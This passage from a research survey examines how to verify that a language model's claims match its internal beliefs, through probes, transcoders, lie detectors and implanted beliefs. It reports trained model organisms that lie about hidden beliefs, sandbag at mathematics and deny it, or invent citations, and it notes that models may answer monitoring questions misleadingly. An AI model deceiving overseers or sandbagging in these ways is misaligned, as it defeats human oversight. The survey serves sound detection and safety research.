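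The extra computation can improve detection. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning and trained a classifier on the graph's structure to recognise wrong steps. On arithmetic, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.54 for probes on the activations and 0.76 for the best method that used less computation. On school mathematics word problems, its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. On those problems, a threshold that caught 95% of wrong steps also flagged 80% of correct ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for routine use.

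### Costs before the first claim and after each update

Every method except prompting takes some work before it can match its first claim, and part of that work has to be repeated when the developer changes the model. For a probe, most of the work is labelling the training text. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled answers for their main probes, but found that labels made for one model's text also work for training a probe on another model. After an update, a developer could probably keep the labelled text, run the new model on it and fit the probe again.

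Transcoders need much more compute and storage. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs and used 300 million tokens of text. The saved activations filled about 4 terabytes after compression from 20. The transcoder had 65,536 features at each of 16 layers. Because these features also write to later layers, the transcoder needs about 20 billion weights for a residual stream of width 2,048, some twenty times as many as the model has.

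A small change to the model may not require training a new transcoder from scratch. After a small edit to a model's facts, *Circuit-Diff* adjusted its existing transcoder in 100 training steps on 181,454 tokens. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead trains features only for the difference between the old model and the new one. Its graphs show what the update added, but a belief about France that the old model already had would not appear as a feature. It's not clear how much of a verbaliser's training a developer would have to repeat after each update.

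None of these figures shows how much a model can change before a method stops working. A developer who updates a model every few weeks would have to test the old probe or dictionary after each update before relying on it.

### Prompts, probes and dictionaries under a budget

At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared cheap and expensive ways of reading a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to difficult factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They compared four main methods:

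- asking the model a yes-or-no question about the text
- training a probe on the activation at the text's last token
- asking the question and training a probe on the activation just before the model answers
- training a probe on dictionary features, using each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text

Asking the model worked well without labelled examples. With enough examples, all the probes could do better than asking, especially at detecting wrong answers. Asking and then probing needed the fewest examples. When no extra computation was available during use, dictionary features beat raw activations on most tasks, but training the dictionary had already taken 136 billion tokens on the base model and 7.7 billion more on the chat version. The dictionary probes also transferred less well than probes on raw activations in two of four tests on new kinds of text. Combining prompts with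 dictionaries added little.

When there are many questions, the model can process fewer tokens if they come after the answer. Suppose a monitor uses 10 questions of 30 tokens each about a 500-token answer. If each question comes first, the model must process the answer again for each one, for a total of 10 × 530 = 5,300 tokens. If the questions come last, it can process the answer once and reuse the result, for a total of 500 + 10 × 30 = 800 tokens.

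Tillman and Mossing recommend asking the model a question and then probing its activations if computation is available during use, and dictionary probes if it is available only beforehand. When matching claims to beliefs, the question may itself produce the judgement, as a contrast pair may. They also worry that a model might recognise the question as a check and answer misleadingly to protect its own output. A probe on the original activations gives the model no such signal. They note that a much smaller model trained for moderation did about as well as their best methods on harassment and violence.

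### A cheap reading first

The obvious compromise is to check every claim with a method that takes little compute and trace only the claims that look suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested this design for matching claims to beliefs, so the calculation here is only an illustration. It uses a 2,000-token answer with 100 claims of 20 tokens each, five of them invented. It assumes that each claim contains one entity and that the first stage is a probe about as good as the better one from Obeso and colleagues, which catches 70% of invented claims with a 10% false-alarm rate.

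The probe flags 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 invented claims and 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 sound ones, on average. About three quarters of the 13 alarms are therefore false. A lower false-alarm rate would help, but it has to be very low to keep a long answer free of them:

| False-alarm rate per sound claim | Expected false alarms in the answer | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 62% |
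| 0.1% | 0.095 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 1% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − f)⁹⁵, where f is the false alarm rate per claim. This formula assumes that false alarms are independent. If they come in clusters, fewer answers will contain one, but the expected number of false alarms stays the same. The problem is worse for a detector that can raise an alarm at every token. Itkin calculates that keeping false alarms to 1% of 120-token answers requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

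False alarms matter less when they only trigger a second check. A contrast pair for each of the 13 flagged claims adds 13 × 40 = 520 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the answer, compared with 4,000 tokens for all 100 claims. A verbaliser run at three positions in each flagged claim generates 13 × 3 × 300 = 11,700 tokens, nearly six times the length of the answer. Running it at every token would generate 600,000. Readable attribution graphs take 14 to 24 minutes each, or three to five hours for the 13 flagged claims, so they belong in a later audit.

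A third stage can save more tokens. If the contrast pairs cleared 80% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real alarms, about five claims would remain. The verbaliser would then write about 4,500 tokens, but the system would catch only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the inventions. Each added stage can lose real cases that no later stage can recover.

The first stage could also be a small separate model that reads the text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of a finished solution. Running the smallest detector would add about 2% to the computation our 27-billion-parameter model needs. On correct solutions to one set of mathematics problems, the smallest detector wrongly flagged about 5% of tokens, and the largest flagged just over 1%.

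For long reasoning, the first stage should ideally find where a mistake begins, since many later steps may depend on it. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) assesses errors in the current step separately from the state of the reasoning so far, and reports over 87% accuracy for both. Roughly a fifth of its steps contained hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged an error would be about 80% accurate on single steps.

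The bigger difficulty is that a reading that takes little compute may miss the cases that need a trace. In the arithmetic experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the probes were barely better than guessing, so using them as a filter would have discarded many of the errors that the graphs could detect. A detector of invented names would also pass "You will need euros" from a model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

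An operator could therefore also check claims with serious consequences, whatever their score, and a random sample of the rest. In the example, 87 claims per answer go unflagged, and 1.5 of them are invented. Checking one in 50 of these over 1,000 answers means 1,740 extra checks, which should include about 30 invented claims that the probe missed. If the checks are reliable, that is enough to estimate roughly how many invented claims the first stage misses.

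## Checking whether a match is correct

Suppose a method matches the statement "You will need euros" to the belief "France uses the euro". To check this match, a researcher needs to know which belief the statement actually depended on. Nobody has a record of this for ordinary statements. Anyone who could make one would already know what the model believed and how it used those beliefs, so they wouldn't need the method.

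Researchers who build lie detectors have also had trouble establishing the correct answers, though their task is easier. A lie detector only has to decide whether a model believes what it wrote, so its answer key needs just one label per statement, "lie" or "honest". If researchers can't be sure of that label, they will find it even harder to be sure which beliefs a statement depends on.

### Three doubts about the labels

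Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome, and raise three doubts about the examples people use.

A model may give a false answer by reflex. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user was named Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. It may internally represent its answer as wrong, or training may have taught it that the right answer depends on the user's name.

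The model may also be playing a role. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts it as a secret service agent who has to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, even though writing false dialogue for a character isn't lying. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. For the larger and newer models, their answers generally described most of the prompts as unconvincing.

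The third doubt matters most for matching, because the prompt may change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, it said it was Qwen. This contradicts what it says without the prompt, so a benchmark that compares the two answers would record a lie. But Smith and colleagues think the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its answer honest. Persuading Gemini that it wasn't Qwen was very hard, and took convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" also didn't work as well, though it should have if Gemini had only been following instructions.

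This undermines the usual way of establishing what a model believes, which is to ask it again in a neutral setting, as von Klinski and colleagues did. That works only if the model holds the same belief under both prompts. Suppose a travel firm tells the model in its instructions that the Eiffel Tower now takes pounds, and the model believes it. When the model writes "pounds" in the firm's brochure, the claim depends on this new belief. But an answer key based on the neutral question would list "France uses the euro", so the correct match would be scored as wrong.

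Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems and found each of them useful but insufficient:

- Looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, makes examples easier to collect. But someone still has to establish the belief, so all three doubts return.
- A model's written reasoning can settle clear cases. If it supplies all the labels, though, every lie the model doesn't write about counts as honest, and nobody can tell a detector of lies from a detector of written plans to lie.
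- Training a known belief into a model leaves open whether the training worked.
- Studying deception in real use gives evidence from actions as well as words, but real cases have many competing explanations.
- A detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. Without examples of strategic lies, nobody can check.

They also doubt that every belief has one exact content. When someone who has forgotten a keycard says, "I left it at home," there may be no fact about whether that person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. An answer key for matching would therefore have to accept a range of wordings. For example, "People in France pay in euros" should count as the same match as "France uses the euro".

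### Models that lie about a known belief

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build a better answer key. They first surveyed seven families of model organisms that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For example, one model that should have believed its user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

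Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some hold a belief about the user's gender and deny it when asked. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, or invent citations in answers about AI safety, and deny that too. For each one, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret behaviour and collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. They had another model tidy the answers, then trained the base model on them without the prompt.

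These models reason in writing before they answer. One model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user it had no information about their gender. Cooney and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Since they had trained the models on such reasoning, the models could have been just imitating it, so they also tested the belief indirectly. For example, they asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", where the adjective's ending depends on the speaker's gender. On questions like this, the gender models based on the older Qwen model acted on the trained belief 60% of the time, and those based on the newer one did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

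Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning, and rates how likely a lie is.
- The Apollo probe, from earlier work, reads activations while the model gives its answer.
- Their own Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other matters and uses the log-probabilities (logprobs) of the two replies.

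For comparison, they also prompted 31 models, with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models. The table compares median results for prompted and trained lies, using the same underlying models for both. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

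| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of ordinary answers, and balanced accuracy depends on that threshold while AUROC doesn't. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, even though its classifications at the chosen threshold were close to chance.

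The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so they were already bad at detecting this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the secret into the model lowered its performance.

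The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because it reads the model's reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had removed every case in which the reasoning didn't reveal the belief. They admit that the whole approach is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore contain only lies that somebody has already detected in some setting. They add that lies one method can detect may be easier for other methods to detect too, so the probes' scores may also be too high. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

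Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later reported better results in *Telling FIBS*, using larger probes that read many tokens at six layers and were trained on 163,016 conversations. In most of these conversations, the falsehood contradicts a well-known fact or something stated earlier, so the label doesn't depend on a guess about the model. They report that the probes work very well in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed. In one test, two model organisms gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the best probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

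This comparison is worth copying in work on matching. Nobody could have told the two denials apart by reading them, so the probe must have used something about the models. But the labels still depend on how the organisms were made. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly supports it, if the model says it once the pressure to deny it is gone, or if the model couldn't have done well in training without taking it to be true. For the hidden goals, they rely on the third criterion, so they infer the belief from the training rather than observe it.

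### Implanting a belief

If researchers use training to supply the correct matches, they need to check that it produces beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with false facts, such as the claim that cakes are usually baked at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Their main method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact is true, and the researchers train the target model on them. They used 40,000 documents per fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time.

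One study of facts implanted in a model measured the depth of the model's belief in three ways. The first was generality, which means that the model uses the fact where nobody has mentioned it, for example when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was robustness, which means that the belief survives a challenge. To test this, the researchers told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Third, they used truth probes to check whether the model represented the implanted fact like things it already took to be true.

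Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true and the real facts that these had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods and tested each probe on a fact it hadn't been trained on. The results depended on how plausible the fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Survived challenges? | Found by the harder probes? |
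|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | Two of five |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Conflict with basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

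A model may still believe an implanted fact even if a probe can pick it out. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly relied on this difference.

Two other methods did worse. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the false fact in its work, but the model often dropped the fact when challenged. Editing the weights directly, following Meng and colleagues' work on the Space Needle, rarely produced a consistent belief.

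An answer key can't just list the beliefs a researcher has implanted, as the gravity example shows. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its claim about a planet's orbit might therefore depend on the implanted belief, even though its criticism of the same physics depends on the old one.

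*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a similar problem. In early experiments, models stated an implanted belief when asked but often didn't act on it in other tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues to check implanted beliefs about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). The beliefs did not protect the model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack.

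In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact a tag in its prompt stated, which would avoid a separate training run for every fact. They were deliberately producing the effect Smith and colleagues warn about. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. On simple questions about new facts, the model acted on the fact without citing the tag or prompt as its source 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. But the model abandoned these beliefs under pushback more easily than beliefs implanted by a dedicated training run.

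They also used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers as the model answered. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the tagged fact was false. In the trained model, they were about as rare for a tagged falsehood as for a true fact. So the trained model probably wasn't internally marking the fact as false, although it might represent disbelief in a way those words don't capture.

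In a further experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. They found that the belief scores mostly rose, but warn that these scores are harder to trust because they had trained the model on nearly the same thing the scores measure. Anyone who trains a model to make its beliefs easy to match would run the same risk.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

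Even with a good answer key, a detector can score well without finding any belief. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples of honest and dishonest answers in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed. Among cases where a model favours text because it is presented as its own, 46% changed.

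Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On kinds of lie they had trained on, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than simply asking. The training carried over when the new lies were superficially similar to the old ones. Training on a model that falsely denied it could draw with text characters helped with a model that hid its skill at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

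Some of the "lies" may not have had a belief behind them. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then chose a wrong answer marked with a star and gave a plausible scientific reason without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that produced the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that answer. In that case the model isn't concealing anything, and training it to confess can't work.

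Another shortcut is to detect lies without looking inside the model. In Cadenza Labs' contest *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), teams built detectors for language models that the organisers had induced to lie in various ways. The research group EleutherAI led the 19 teams for most of July. Its main method used only a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which answered the question itself, split the suspect model's reply into separate factual claims, and decided whether the reply was deceptive. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised it only to 0.945.

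The method is largely fact-checking. It works because language models learn from much the same text, so a question the judge can answer is likely to be one the suspect can answer too. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions for Gemma 3 27B. The model had answered 60 of them correctly five times out of five and the other 60 incorrectly every time. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. That reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, so a judge can't use its wording to tell them apart. Three judges still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking only whether the Qwen judge could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the researchers compared only questions the judge could answer, or only questions it couldn't, the judges did no better than chance.

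A method for matching claims to beliefs could succeed in the same way. A language model given the sentence "You will need euros to visit the Eiffel Tower", but no activations, will probably output that the tower is in France and that France uses the euro. If the answer key lists those beliefs, the model gets full marks. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model under study is especially able to guess this way. Any test of matching therefore needs a control that receives only the text, and cases where that control can't succeed.

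EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on a wide range of datasets. Each probe ranked honest and deceptive answers in the wrong order on at least one dataset, so using a model's internals instead of its text does not prevent errors either.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Training a model to report its own beliefs would avoid the need for an outside detector. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described why this is difficult, and called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge". People can reward correct answers only when they can check them, but they most want honest answers about things they can't check.

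In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into mathematics. An agent observes some facts o and answers a question about a variable Y. Its beliefs form a model A of how the variables in its environment affect one another. The answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′,

which means that y is the agent's own best guess. An evaluator gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's best guess about Y and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own is an evaluation simulator.

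In one of their examples, an engineer trains an agent to judge whether programs are correct, and the agent can find bugs that the engineer would miss.

| Program | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training, plainly correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| In training, obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| After training, hidden bug | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

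Both agents earn the full reward throughout training. They differ only on the hidden bug, which training never included. The main theorem generalises this. The training procedure may produce the simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if the procedure does not favour some agents over others when all perform perfectly in training.

Harder training cases help only if the evaluator can judge them. If the hidden bug were in the training data and the engineer's mistakes followed a learnable pattern, training would penalize the honest agent but not the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this situation, under some technical conditions, every optimal agent is a simulator.

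The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, most of which make honesty easier to achieve. They assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so translating between them is not a problem, that every question clearly refers to one of these variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. An impossibility result that holds under these easy conditions probably also holds under harder ones. The more questionable assumption is that training is indifferent between agents that score equally well. A real training procedure may favour some of these agents over others, perhaps because they are simpler, and nobody knows whether that makes honest agents more likely.

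The "impossibility" result is also limited. The main theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest agent, but not how likely the training is to fail. It applies to feedback that depends only on what the agent does, and Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a model's internals to future work. If a tool could read the agent's best guess about the hidden bug, a developer could reward the agent for reporting that guess, although Sutradhar and Roger's experience suggests that training against such a reading could make the reading unreliable.

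The same argument applies to a matching method that learns from people's judgements. Suppose people label each claim with the belief they think it rested on, and they are right in every training example. The method could learn either to find the belief the model used or to predict what a person would say. These give different answers when a model writes "euros" out of habit, or because it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, since a person would probably say it believes the tower is in Paris. Labels from experiments avoid part of this problem. Li, Guo and colleagues trained their explainer models on what happened when they changed the activations, so the training did not reward matching a person's guess.

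### Two beliefs behind one claim

These tests measure whether a model holds a belief or is lying, not whether a claim has been matched to the right belief. A model that firmly believes France uses the euro may still not use that belief when it writes "euros", so checking a match also requires finding out which belief produced the claim.

Implanted beliefs offer a way to test that. Suppose a researcher invents an island called Tarsil and trains models on documents that support two beliefs:

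- Tarsil belongs to the country of Meron, which uses the oran.
- The only ferry to Tarsil takes nothing but orans.

Either belief is enough to produce the claim "You will need orans to visit Tarsil", and a researcher can change one without changing the other.

A method that merely detects which belief is present would pass the simplest test, in which some models are given only the belief about the country and others only the belief about the ferry. All of them would write the same sentence, and the method would have to identify the belief behind it. Since each model has only one of the two beliefs, the belief it holds is also the one it uses.

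So every model should hold both beliefs, and the models should differ in which one they use. A researcher might also train them on questions about other invented islands, where the country and the ferry point to different currencies, teaching half of the models to give the country's currency and the other half to give the ferry's. On Tarsil, both point to the same currency, so all the models still write "orans".

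To find out which belief a model really uses, the researcher makes copies of it and alters one belief in each. In one copy, Tarsil belongs to Sovia, which uses the mun. In another, the ferry takes only muns. The copies' answers supply the key:

| With the country altered | With the ferry altered | Belief the original claim used |
|---|---|---|
| "Muns" | "Orans" | The country |
| "Orans" | "Muns" | The ferry |
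| "Muns" | "Muns" | Both, since changing either one changes the claim |
| "Orans" | "Orans" | Unclear: perhaps a direct link between Tarsil and orans |

In the last case, the researcher can alter both beliefs in a further copy. If that copy still answers "orans", something else is producing the claim. The researcher should replace the beliefs rather than delete them, because a model that loses one of two sufficient sources may use the other.

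The method under test is given only the original model and its sentence, and must identify which belief the sentence depended on. If the models divide evenly between country and ferry, guessing is right half the time. The researcher should count models, not islands, because one lucky guess about a model's habit would give the right answer for all of that model's islands. With 20 models, a method that guesses has about a 25% chance of getting at least 12 right, but only a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. A language model given only the text should also score about half. A higher score would mean that the wording reveals which belief was used.

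The earlier experiments suggest some precautions. The facts should be invented but plausible, because Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs take hold best when nothing the model already knows contradicts them. Inventing the facts also prevents a judge from relying on shared knowledge. The documents should never include advice to bring orans, or the model could repeat it without using either belief. Similarly, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* uses documents that describe what the authorities reward but never show AI models acting on it. The researcher should also use questions that don't involve money to check that each model holds both beliefs, and should confirm that altering one belief leaves the other in place.

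Those checks still rely on the model's behaviour, so the circularity that Cooney and colleagues describe remains. But the checks only have to show that the model holds both beliefs. The altered copies then show which belief it used, so that part of the key doesn't come from a lie detector or a person's guess. Retraining might change a model's habits along with the belief, so the researcher should repeat each alteration and discard models whose copies give different results.

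Twenty models with two altered copies each would require at least 60 training runs. Sutradhar and Roger's approach could reduce that to one or two by putting both beliefs in the prompt, where each alteration would change only one line. The prompt wouldn't reveal which belief the model used, because it would contain both in either case. However, this approach would test beliefs that the model reads in its context, while a claim like "You will need euros" usually depends on beliefs that the model recalls from its weights.
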